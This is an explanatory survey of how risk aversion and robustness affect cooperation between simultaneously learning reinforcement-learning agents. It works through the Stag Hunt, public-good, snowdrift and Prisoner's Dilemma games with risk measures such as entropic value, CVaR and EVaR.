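# Risk aversion and robustness as routes to cooperation between agents that learn at the same time

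## Why do agents that learn at the same time lose cooperation?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. After acting, it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and it changes its policy to increase its expected reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same setting, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. These agents often settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Sometimes they reach the better outcome and then lose it.

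Policy-gradient methods, a large family, change the policy in small steps. The agent tries an action and compares the reward with a baseline, usually the average of its recent rewards. The action becomes more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the action's advantage. Subtracting a baseline makes individual steps less noisy without changing their average direction. Many experiments in this field use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one step can change the policy.

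### Independent learners

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each a single-agent method and let it treat the others as part of its surroundings. Such an independent learner updates its own policy from its own experience, without access to the other agents' parameters, rewards or learning rules. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea to independent Q-learning, a 1993 algorithm of Tan's in which each agent separately estimates what its actions are worth. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguished learners that ignore the other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) points out that independent learning works very well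 in games where one side can gain only what the other loses.

Single-agent methods assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of outcomes. A learning partner breaks this assumption. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) explains that rewards and state changes depend on what all the agents do, so they shift whenever a partner's policy shifts, even though the rules of the environment stay the same. This is called non-stationarity, and it means that an agent's best action changes as its partners change their behaviour. Independent learners therefore lose their guarantees of convergence. In some environments they also cannot distinguish chance events from a partner's exploration, which *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) names as a reason why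 they can miss the best policy. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) reports an argument that non-stationarity can also help in growing populations, by pushing agents to explore where they would otherwise have stayed on a plateau.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which policy gradient copes badly with even a mild change in its opponent's play. The learner plays matching pennies, in which it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent does not learn and plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. If the learner also has a third action that forfeits the round, its shortfall against the best fixed choice grows in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an older algorithm, Hedge, stays constant. The difference arises because policy gradient, unlike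 Hedge, multiplies each change in an action's score by the action's current probability, so an action that has fallen out of use comes back slowly, however good it has since become.

### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is the standard game for studying this kind of failure. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) traces the game to Rousseau's discourse on inequality, where hunters tracking a stag must each decide whether to stay at their post or chase a passing hare. The payoffs below come from *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives the row player's reward, then the column player's.

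| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

Hare pays 2 whatever the partner does. Stag pays 5 in company and −5 alone. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, stag is worth 5q − 5(1 − q) on average, which is 10q − 5. Stag and hare are equally good when 10q − 5 = 2, so the cooperation threshold is

p* = (2 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.7.

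A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average reward, should hunt stag if it expects its partner to do so more than 70% of the time, and hare otherwise.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, mutual stag and mutual hare. A player who switches alone drops from 5 to 2 in the first and from 2 to −5 in the second. There is also a third equilibrium, in which both hunt stag with probability 0.7, but the smallest disturbance sends learners away from it. Mutual stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that pays everyone most. Mutual hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one that is best when each player is very unsure what the other will do. Risk dominance is tested against a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin, which makes stag worth 0 on average and hare 2. In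 a two-action symmetric game of this kind, hare is therefore risk-dominant whenever p* is above one half. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this inequality, but their description of the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one that learners reach from more starting points agrees with the version here.

### The feedback loop

Write p for the probability that a learner hunts stag and q for its partner's. Most policy-gradient agents set p through a score that can take any value, and a higher score means a higher probability. With two actions, one score is enough. When the learner happens to hunt stag, the score moves by (1 − p) times the advantage of stag. When it happens to hunt hare, the score moves by −p times the advantage of hare. Stag comes up with probability p and hare with probability 1 − p, so the average step is proportional to

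p(1 − p)(10q − 7).

The baseline cancels because it lowers both advantages by the same amount. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the general form for any symmetric matrix game, in which each action's score changes by the action's probability times the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. The formula gives the change in the score. Under policy gradient, the change in the probability has a further factor of p(1 − p), which alters its speed but never its sign. Under the replicator equation, a model from evolutionary biology of how strategies spread through a population, the probability changes at exactly the rate p(1 − p)(10q − 7).

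The sign depends only on 10q − 7, and so only on the partner's probability q of hunting stag. Two learners who both hunt stag with probability 0.75 raise each other's probability until both hunt stag nearly always. If both start at 0.65, each hunts stag a little less, which makes stag less rewarding on average for the partner, who then hunts it less too. This can happen without any conflict of interest, since both learners prefer throughout the payoff of 5 from hunting stag together to the 2 from hunting hare.

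If one learner starts above the threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on which crosses first, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the details of the learning rule then matter. Under the replicator equation, a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.5 reaches mutual stag, whereas a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.4 ends at mutual hare. A curve called the separatrix divides the starting points that lead to each outcome, and *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) derives its exact shape for a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3. In that game, about 26% of all starting points lead to mutual stag. The same calculation with a threshold of 0.7 gives about 22%.

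Policy gradient does about as well in simulation. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, started pairs of learners from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of probabilities and found that 27% of the starting points led to mutual stag. The share rose to 42.6% when each learner accounted for how its current policy would change the partner's later updates. In a companion test on 100 random starts, learners that accounted only for their own later updates did no better than ordinary policy gradient. This is fairly direct evidence that independent learners do poorly here because they ignore the partner's learning, but accounting for it requires information that an independent learner does not have. The improvement also did not clearly carry over to neural networks. In a cooperative cooking game, most runs of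 every method scored nothing, and a single successful run produced most of the apparent gain.

Random starts also explain a theorem in Tang and colleagues, which gives an upper bound of 1 − (p*)² on the chance that policy gradient finds mutual stag. Two learners who both start below p* can only become less likely to hunt stag, and with uniformly random starts both start below it with probability (p*)². The bound is loose for the game above, at 51%, but it tightens as the penalty for hunting stag alone grows. Tang and colleagues also ran PPO on a version with rewards of 4 for mutual stag, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, 1 for mutual hare, and between −5 and −100 for hunting stag alone. These penalties put the threshold between 0.86 and 0.99. The runs rarely reached mutual stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

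### How much exploration mutual stag can survive

Learners explore: they sometimes take an action that they do not currently rate best, to find out what it pays. Suppose that both players have settled on stag, but that in every round each of them, with probability d, picks one of the two actions at random. Half of the random picks are stag anyway, so the partner hunts stag with probability 1 − d/2. Stag remains the best reply only while

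1 − d/2 ≥ 0.7, so d may not exceed 0.6.

At d = 0.2 stag is worth 4 on average, at d = 0.4 it is worth 3, and at d = 0.6 it is worth 2, no more than hare. Most training schemes use far less than 60 per cent exploration once an agent has found a good policy. The drop in stag's average value is therefore not enough to explain how exploration destroys cooperation in this game.

Other games leave much less room for exploration. The general limit is d = 2(1 − p*), which is just under 2% in the harshest version that Tang and colleagues tested. Having more partners lowers the limit further. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the chance that at least one of n agents explores in a round as 1 − (1 − e)^n, where e is each agent's exploration rate. With ten agents at 5%, that is 40%. Half of the random picks are still stag, so a hunter's nine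 partners all choose stag with probability (1 − d/2)^9. If the hunt fails whenever one hunter is missing, this probability has to stay above 0.7, which requires d to be below about 8%, compared with 60% for a single partner. The literature calls this disruption from other agents' exploration the alter-exploration problem.

Averages also hide the noise in the rewards a learner receives. If both agents hunt stag with probability 0.9, the average reward is 3.8, so a successful hunt has an advantage of +1.2 and a hunt alone has an advantage of −8.8. One hunt alone therefore weighs as much as about seven successful ones. Noise can mislead a learner even when its partner hunts stag 80% of the time, well above the threshold of 0.7. In about one in five batches of sixteen hunts, the learner's average reward will fall below the 2 it would have got from hare, and learning from that batch alone would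 push it towards hare. Ganguly and colleagues make the same point using the variance of the stag reward, which here is 100q(1 − q). At the threshold, the standard deviation is about 4.6 while the average advantage of stag over hare is zero, so luck largely determines which way the pair goes when q is close to 0.7.

### Finding cooperation and keeping it

Untrained learners face a different problem from a pair that already cooperates. A new agent typically picks its actions more or less at random, and against a partner who hunts stag half the time, hunting stag earns 0 on average while hunting hare earns 2. Each agent therefore learns to value stag less because its partner is inexperienced, and both stop trying it before either might have become a reliable partner. This problem, in which good joint actions look bad while the partner still acts randomly, is called relative overgeneralisation.

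The problem has stayed much the same over the years, though its name and the proposed remedies have changed. After work by Tan and by Claus and Boutilier in the 1990s, Lauer and Riedmiller proposed a learner in 2000 that raises its estimate of an action after good results but never lowers it after bad ones. The 2019 review explains that this approach assumes low rewards come from teammates' poor exploration. A later survey, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, lists five causes of failed coordination, including non-stationarity, alter-exploration and "shadowed equilibria", in which penalties for miscoordination hide the best joint action. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that relative overgeneralisation also hinders policy gradient in games with continuous actions. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*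 (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes further ways to avoid it.

Ganguly and colleagues study how cooperation can be kept in a pair that already hunts stag nearly always. In the fuller workshop version of their paper, they distinguish two ways the partner may depart from stag: exploration, which is temporary, and drift, which is a lasting change in the partner's policy. An agent that observes only actions cannot tell a few exploratory choices of hare from the beginning of a drift. They argue that keeping cooperation is harder than finding it, because finding it requires only that the learning steps point towards stag on average, while keeping it requires that they do so under every episode's noise. That requirement is stricter than necessary, since a pair with small learning steps averages over many episodes and can recover from a dip in cooperation.

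Two claims in the same paper do not hold as stated: that mutual stag is exponentially unstable under ordinary learning, and that an agent's collapse is irreversible once its own stag probability falls below the threshold. In the paper's formula for the collapse, the probability sinks towards p* from above without ever crossing it. And the direction of a learner's next step depends on its partner's probability rather than its own, which is why the pair at 0.9 and 0.5 climbs back. A more defensible claim is that a run of bad luck, or a partner's drift, can carry both learners across the separatrix, after which the feedback loop takes them the rest of the way to hare. The return is then slow even if one partner changes its policy. At p = 0.01 the factor p(1 − p) is about a twenty-fifth of its value at one half, and the learner almost never hunts stag, so it gathers little evidence that stag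 has become worth hunting.

Researchers disagree about whether making agents more cautious would help if uncertainty about the partner is what undermines cooperation. Ganguly and colleagues argue that an agent which penalises variable rewards will need a more reliable partner before it hunts stag, because the reward for hunting stag varies. They apply the caution to learning instead. Their algorithm, RATTL, takes smaller learning steps after a stag hunt when the partner is hard to predict. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) goes further and favours risk-seeking agents, which give more weight to the best outcomes and so tolerate the risk of hunting alone. Yet other researchers have proved that players who are wary of their partners can cooperate more than risk-neutral ones. These results need not contradict each other, because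 the case against caution depends on the selfish action also being the safe one, which is true in the Stag Hunt but not in every game.

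## What does it mean for a learner to be risk-averse or robust?

A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average reward in return for protection against bad outcomes. A robust agent assumes its model of the world may be wrong and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within some limit. The two ideas developed in different fields, but for many objectives they lead to the same calculation. For cooperation, what the agent is cautious about matters more than whether it is risk-averse or robust. An agent that guards only against faulty sensors or a slippery floor is not protected if its partner stops cooperating.

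### Three ways to value a gamble

If the partner in the Stag Hunt above chooses by tossing a coin, hunting stag pays 5 or −5 with equal probability. The average payoff is 0, but a cautious agent values this gamble at less than 0. How much less depends on the measure it uses.

The entropic value of a random reward X is

V(X) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)],

where E stands for the average, log is the natural logarithm and λ is the degree of risk aversion. The exponential gives bad outcomes far more weight than good ones, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. A certain reward keeps its value, so hare is worth 2 at every λ. The gamble loses value as λ grows:

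| λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entropic value of the gamble** | −0.12 | −1.20 | −3.63 | −4.31 | −4.93 |

The entropic value is close to the average minus λ/2 times the variance when λ is small, and it approaches the worst outcome, here −5, as λ grows.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes, where a number α fixes what share of outcomes counts as the worst. At α = 0.5 the worst half of the gamble consists entirely of losses, so its CVaR is −5. At α = 0.8 the worst 80% contains all the losses and some of the wins, and the CVaR is

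(0.5 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5) / 0.8 = −1.25.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. It is zero when p and q agree, and large when p makes likely what q makes rare. EVaR is the lowest average reward under any probabilities p whose KL divergence from the true ones is at most log(1/α). At α = 0.8 this limit is 0.22, which allows the chance of losing to rise from 50% to 82%, so the gamble's EVaR is about −3.2. Ganguly and colleagues, who write both measures as losses and so with the opposite sign, note that EVaR is always at least as cautious as CVaR.

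Ganguly and colleagues also approximate EVaR with a formula that subtracts too little for risk. If rewards follow a normal distribution, EVaR is the average minus √(2 log(1/α)) standard deviations, but they subtract only 1 − α standard deviations. At α = 0.5, they subtract 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.18.

### Why a risk-averse objective can also be a robust one

The entropic value has a second form, known as its dual:

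V(X) = the minimum over p of { E_p[X] + KL(p, q)/λ }.

Here q stands for the true probabilities and E_p for the average under p. An imaginary adversary replaces q with p to hurt the agent, but doing so adds KL(p, q)/λ to the agent's total. The adversary minimizes this total by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(−λX) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the gamble at λ = 0.1, this raises the chance of losing from 50% to 73%. The average reward falls to −2.31, the added term is 1.11, and the total is −1.20, as in the table above. A larger λ makes the added term smaller for any given p, so the adversary changes the probabilities more.

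An agent that maximises the entropic value is therefore also preparing for a worst case. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) uses the general version of this result, in which every convex risk measure corresponds to an adversary with some penalty, though not necessarily KL divergence. A convex risk measure assigns no more risk to a reward that is never lower than another, falls by exactly the amount of any sure payment added to the reward, and never penalises mixing two gambles.

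CVaR and EVaR fit the same description, except that their adversaries face a limit on how far they can change the probabilities instead of a penalty for changing them. The CVaR adversary can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/α. At α = 0.8, it can raise the chance of losing to 62.5%, which again gives −1.25. Any probabilities within this limit are also within EVaR's KL limit, so EVaR is always at least as cautious as CVaR.

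A penalty, as in the entropic value, and a fixed limit, as in CVaR, respond differently when the rewards change scale. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* to prove that no fixed limit can reproduce the entropic value. If the gamble pays 10 or −10 instead of 5 or −5, its CVaR doubles from −1.25 to −2.5, while its entropic value at λ = 0.1 more than triples, from −1.20 to −4.34. How cautious a given λ makes an agent therefore depends on the size of the rewards. An agent with λ = 1 in a game with rewards of ±5 is as cautious as one with λ = 0.1 in a game with rewards of ±50.

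### Caution about the environment

The dual form does not specify which probabilities the adversary may change. In robust reinforcement learning for a single agent, the adversary changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The agent starts from a nominal model, often a simulator, that gives the probability of each next state. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) lets the adversary choose any model within a fixed KL divergence of the nominal one. It derives bounds on how much data a learner needs to find the policy with the best worst-case performance.

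Robust Markov games extend this to several agents. In a Markov game, the players act over many steps, and their joint actions determine the rewards and the chance of moving to each next state. In the robust version, each player prepares for the worst set of transition probabilities. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that this literature covers uncertainty about the environment but not about the opponents' strategies.

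Robust value factorisation has the same restriction. Value factorisation trains a team that shares one reward. During training, it estimates the value of the team's joint actions and splits it into a separate value function for each agent. After training, each agent acts alone and picks the action its own function rates highest. This works only if the separate choices together form the best joint action. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail when each agent prepares for its own worst case, because the environment that is worst for one agent need not be the worst for the team. The paper's method instead finds the environment that is worst for the team and calculates every agent's values in that one. It did better than non-robust versions under changed conditions, both in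 a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings and in StarCraft battles.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the true value of each joint action, provided the real environment lies inside the set the team prepared for. That value assumes the team acts optimally afterwards, so the theorem does not cover a teammate who keeps departing from the trained policy.

An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment, so robustness to the environment also protects it from the partner, but only while the partner stays close to the nominal model. Suppose the learner built its model when the partner hunted stag 90% of the time, and it allows for a KL divergence of up to 0.1. It is then prepared for a partner who hunts stag as little as 74% of the time. A partner that keeps learning can drop below 74%, where the guarantee no longer applies.

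### Caution about the partner, and about the learning step

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines strategic risk aversion with the dual form above. The agent judges its policy by how well it does when an adversary takes the partner's place and incurs a penalty of KL/λ for departing from the partner's policy. In a single round of the Stag Hunt, the partner is the only source of chance, so caution about the reward and caution about the partner are the same thing. In longer games with random events they differ, and Gonzales and colleagues penalize each separately, on the grounds that the environment stays the same while the partners' strategies change.

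The adversary starts from the partner's current policy, so its starting point moves as the partner learns, which is an advantage over a fixed set of environments. But the agent still prepares only for departures from what the partner does now, and does not predict what the partner will do after many more updates.

The adversary's timing also matters. Mazumdar and colleagues distinguish an aggregate version, in which the adversary chooses one replacement for the partner against the agent's whole policy, from an action-dependent version, in which it chooses a separate replacement for each action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or −1 depending on the partner, and another gives the opposite reward. An agent that mixes the two equally averages 0 whatever the partner does, so its policy has a value of 0 under the aggregate version. The value is below 0 under the action-dependent version,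 because the adversary can lower each action's reward separately. Mazumdar and colleagues describe the aggregate version as more conservative, but a policy's value is never lower under it than under the action-dependent version. In both versions the agent is indifferent to the randomness of its own choices, and without this indifference an equilibrium might not exist.

Some risk-sensitive team methods consider only the worst total rewards, not what caused them. In *DRIMA*, Son, Kim and colleagues separate the sources of risk by giving agents one level of caution for the environment and another for their teammates, whose choices are uncertain because the agents cannot communicate. In StarCraft battles, their method improved results most clearly when agents explored heavily during training. It also performed well when some teammates acted randomly or adversarially during testing. The tests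 did not include teammates that were still learning.

Ganguly and colleagues apply caution to a third target, the noise in the agent's own learning step. Their method, RATTL, keeps the ordinary reward objective and changes only the size of the steps. They describe it as EVaR applied to the variance of the update, but the rule is a damping factor. It involves no worst case over probabilities, so we can't use the dual form to identify what it protects against.

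### Actions that the partner never plays

Under KL divergence, the adversary never uses an action that the partner never plays, and this limitation matters for cooperation. Each term in the sum is p log(p/q), which is infinite when the adversary gives an action some probability (p > 0) and the partner gives it none (q = 0). *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows that a wider family of divergences has the same problem. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that players in a game therefore get no protection against actions that nobody uses in equilibrium.

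In the Stag Hunt the effect is abrupt. An agent with λ = 1 values hunting stag as follows:

| Partner hunts stag | 100% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entropic value of stag** | 5 | 3.84 | 1.86 | −0.40 |

The agent prefers hare, which is worth 2, even if the partner defects only once in a thousand rounds. But if the partner never defects, the agent values stag at 5 whatever λ is, so it is no better prepared for a first defection than a risk-neutral agent.

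With the entropic value, very large values of λ lead to worst-case play only if the partner gives every action some probability. Qu, Zhang and colleagues and Gonzales and colleagues both describe this result without the condition. If neither player randomises, mutual stag remains an equilibrium at every λ, although worst-case play would be to hunt hare.

The usual remedy is to keep policies random by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Risk-averse quantal response equilibria already include this randomness, because their players are both cautious and slightly random. With an entropy weight of ε, a risk-neutral player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/ε). If such a partner expects the agent to hunt stag, it would get 5 from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare, so it hunts hare with probability 1/(1 + exp(3/ε)).

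A little randomness is not enough, however. At ε = 1 the partner hunts hare 4.7% of the time, and an agent with λ = 1 values stag at −1.95. At ε = 0.2 the partner hunts hare about three times in ten million rounds. To make hare certain, the adversary would incur a penalty of about 15 to do 10 worth of damage, so it hardly tampers, and the agent values stag at 4.99. The less random the partner is, the more risk-averse the agent has to be before its caution has any effect. Learning from experience makes this harder still. An agent can give extra weight only to outcomes it has seen, and at ε = 0.2 the partner would never hunt hare in most training runs, unless an adversary took its place during training.

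Lanzetti and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with optimal transport, which measures how much probability must move between actions, and how far. The distance then stays finite even when probability moves to an unused action. If stag and hare are one unit apart and the limit is 0.1, the adversary can make a perfectly reliable partner hunt hare 10% of the time, which lowers the value of stag from 5 to 4. At a limit of 0.3, stag is worth no more than hare.

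The main example is a self-driving car approaching a family who want to cross the road. If the car keeps its speed and the family waits, neither gains by changing alone, but if the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. A KL adversary could not consider the family crossing, because the family never crosses in that equilibrium. Complete worst-case play is too cautious, because the car stops while the family waits, and nobody moves. With a suitable transport limit, the car slows down while the family waits.

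A drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide how far apart the actions are. Qu, Zhang and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because policy-optimisation software already uses it. Ganguly and colleagues assume that the partner's policy varies within a transport limit, but the EVaR objective they criticise uses KL divergence, so an agent with that objective would be unprepared for some of the changes they assume.

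### Symbols that change direction

The papers use the same few letters for different things, and sometimes for opposite ones.

| Source | Symbol | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Mazumdar and colleagues | τ | more caution |
| | ε | more randomness |
| Qu, Zhang and colleagues | τ | more caution |
| | ε | more randomness |
| Gonzales and colleagues | τ | more caution by definition, less in a later passage |
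| | ε | less randomness |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | β | more risk-seeking |
| Ganguly and colleagues | β in EVaR | more caution |
| | β in RATTL | smaller steps after a stag hunt |

Gonzales and colleagues define an objective that approaches the worst case as τ grows, but they equate greater risk aversion with a smaller τ when they discuss stability. Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign in the dual form, so an imaginary helper raises the reward instead of an adversary lowering it.

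Ganguly and colleagues use β both for the level of EVaR, which lies between 0 and 1, and for RATTL's damping strength, which can be any number above −4. They also call a positive β risk-averse in their introduction and risk-seeking in their main experiment. For any objective of this kind, a parameter measures caution if raising it moves the value of the gamble between 5 and −5 towards −5. RATTL's damping strength does not measure caution by this test, because it changes how fast the agent learns and leaves the gamble's value at 0.

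## In which games does caution make cooperating more attractive?

A cautious agent acts as if its partner were less likely to cooperate than the partner really is. This gives the agent a reason to do the work in a game where one agent's work is enough for both, but a reason to hunt hare rather than stag in the Stag Hunt.

### Comparing the spreads

Suppose that two players each either cooperate or defect, with these payoffs for the row player:

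| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S | R − S |
| **Defect** | T | P | T − P |

The spread of an action is how much the player loses if the partner defects instead of cooperating. In the Stag Hunt above, hunting stag has a spread of 10 and hunting hare has a spread of 0.

If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating pays S + q(R − S) on average, with a variance of q(1 − q)(R − S)². Defecting pays P + q(T − P), with a variance of q(1 − q)(T − P)². For small λ, subtracting λ/2 times the variance from each average gives

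V(cooperate) − V(defect) ≈ difference in averages − (λ/2) q(1 − q) [(R − S)² − (T − P)²].

Where the averages are equal, only the last term remains, and a cautious agent prefers the action with the smaller spread.

The result also holds exactly, provided that both spreads are positive or one of them is zero. Suppose that both actions pay m on average and that the spread of cooperating is k times that of defecting, with k above 1. Whatever the partner does, defecting then pays the same as a mixture with weight 1/k on cooperating and the remaining weight on a sure payment of m. A convex risk measure never penalises such a mixture. If it also never values a gamble above its average, then

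V(defect) ≥ (1/k) V(cooperate) + (1 − 1/k) m ≥ V(cooperate).

The same argument with the actions swapped covers games in which defecting has the larger spread of payoffs. Economists call the wider gamble a mean-preserving spread of the narrower one. The argument applies to the entropic value, CVaR and EVaR. It fails if the partner's cooperation raises the payoff from one action and lowers the payoff from the other, because the imaginary adversary would then have to make the partner cooperate less to lower the first payoff and more to lower the second.

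Cooperation has the larger spread (R − S > T − P) exactly when R − T > S − P, meaning that switching from defection to cooperation helps a player more when the partner cooperates than when the partner defects. This is always true in a Stag Hunt, where R is above T and S is below P. It is never true in games where the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Within each of these two classes, the direction of caution's effect therefore does not depend on the exact payoffs, as long as the partner's cooperation never lowers a player's payoff from either action.

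### How far the thresholds move

Two actions have the same entropic value when exp(−λ × payoff) has the same average for both. Solving for the partner's probability of cooperating gives

q/(1 − q) = [exp(−λS) − exp(−λP)] / [exp(−λT) − exp(−λR)].

Of the three games in the table, the agent cooperates in the Stag Hunt when q is above the threshold, and in the other two when q is below it.

| Game | R, S, T, P | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
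|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | 5, −5, 2, 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| **Public good, one contributor enough** | 0.6, 0.6, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| **Snowdrift** | 3, 1, 5, 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.94 | almost 1 |

The threshold rises with λ in every row. In the Stag Hunt, this makes cooperation harder. At λ = 0.5, the agent hunts stag only if its partner does so at least 98% of the time. The variance approximation gives a threshold of 91%, so it understates the increase when λ is not small.

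The public good game comes from Qu, Zhang and colleagues. Both players receive 1 if at least one contributes, and each contributor pays 0.4. A contributor therefore always gets 0.6, while a player who holds back gets 1 or 0, depending on its partner. A risk-neutral player should contribute if its partner does so less than 60% of the time. At λ = 5, this threshold rises to 96%. The threshold moves more slowly with λ than in the Stag Hunt, partly because the payoffs are smaller.

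The effect reverses if the good requires both contributions. A lone contributor then gets −0.4, while a player who holds back gets 0 whatever the other does. The game becomes a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 0.40, which rises to 0.52 at λ = 1 and 0.87 at λ = 5. The cost and benefit are the same as before, but contributing is now the risky action, so caution discourages it.

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather sit in the car while the other shovels, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Unlike in the public good above, a player who cooperates does better with help, getting 3 instead of 1. The spread in payoffs is still smaller for cooperating (2) than for defecting (5), which makes cooperating more attractive to a cautious player.

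CVaR has effects in the same directions, with simpler arithmetic. If the partner's cooperation raises the payoff of each action or leaves it unchanged, the CVaR adversary multiplies the partner's probability of defecting by up to 1/α. The new threshold is 1 − α(1 − q*), where q* is the risk-neutral threshold. At α = 0.5, the Stag Hunt threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.85, the public-good threshold from 0.60 to 0.80, and the snowdrift threshold from 0.33 to 0.67.

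Ganguly and colleagues are right that a cautious objective raises the threshold for cooperation in the Stag Hunt. But their conclusion that worst-case methods are counterproductive in cooperative settings is too broad, because the public good game has no safe selfish action. Qu, Zhang and colleagues are more careful about the limits of their case, since they report that caution lowered performance in some of the games they tested.

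### Free-riding in the public good

Thresholds describe one player's reply to a given partner. In the public goods game where one contributor is enough, two risk-neutral players can also settle into a lasting pattern in which one contributes and the other free-rides. Qu, Zhang and colleagues study how caution affects this pattern when both players' choices are also slightly random, with an entropy weight of ε = 0.2.

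Suppose the players contribute with probabilities x and y. The first player's adversary replaces y with a lower probability z, where

z/(1 − z) = [y/(1 − y)] exp(−λ(1 − x)).

The less the player contributes itself, the more damage a defecting partner does, and the further the adversary lowers z. A cautious free-rider therefore has to plan for a partner who stops working. At equilibrium, the player's own probability satisfies

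ε log(x/(1 − x)) = 0.6 − z,

and the same two equations hold for the second player with x and y swapped. Without caution there are three equilibria, one symmetric and two in which one player does most of the contributing. Qu, Zhang and colleagues show that the two unequal equilibria move together as λ grows and merge into the symmetric one, a change that mathematicians call a pitchfork bifurcation. Solving the equations numerically puts the merger at λ ≈ 0.83, where each player contributes about 60% of the time.

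| λ | Contributions with free-riding | Contributions without free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% and 20% | 56% each |
| 0.5 | 84% and 28% | 58% each |
| 1 | no such equilibrium | 61% each |
| 5 | no such equilibrium | 73% each |

Removing the free-riding lowers this pair's total payoff. At λ = 0, the unequal pair produces the good 91% of the time, and the main contributor gets 0.55 while the free-rider gets 0.83. At λ = 1, the equal pair produces it only 85% of the time, because the two players sometimes both contribute and sometimes both hold back. Each gets about 0.60. Caution therefore raises the main contributor's payoff by about 0.05 and lowers the free-rider's by about 0.23.

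The case for the symmetric equilibrium is stronger when the players may later meet someone else, because two free-riders from different pairs would produce the good only 35% of the time. Caution also raises each player's payoff in that equilibrium, from 0.58 at λ = 0 to 0.63 at λ = 5.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, T is above R and P is above S, so defecting pays more whatever the partner does. With the common payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, cooperating has a smaller spread than defecting (3 versus 4), but there is no threshold at which the average payoffs are equal and the smaller spread could tip the choice. Any monotone risk measure, meaning one that never ranks an action lower for paying more in every case, values defecting at least as highly as cooperating, so caution cannot reverse the choice at any λ.

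The mean minus a multiple of the variance is not a monotone measure, so an agent that maximises it can choose an action that pays less whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates half the time, cooperating pays 1.5 on average with a variance of 2.25, and defecting pays 3 with a variance of 4. With λ = 2, the agent would value cooperating at −0.75 and defecting at −1, so it would cooperate even though defecting pays more against either action. An experiment in which variance-penalising agents cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore show only that the penalty is badly designed.

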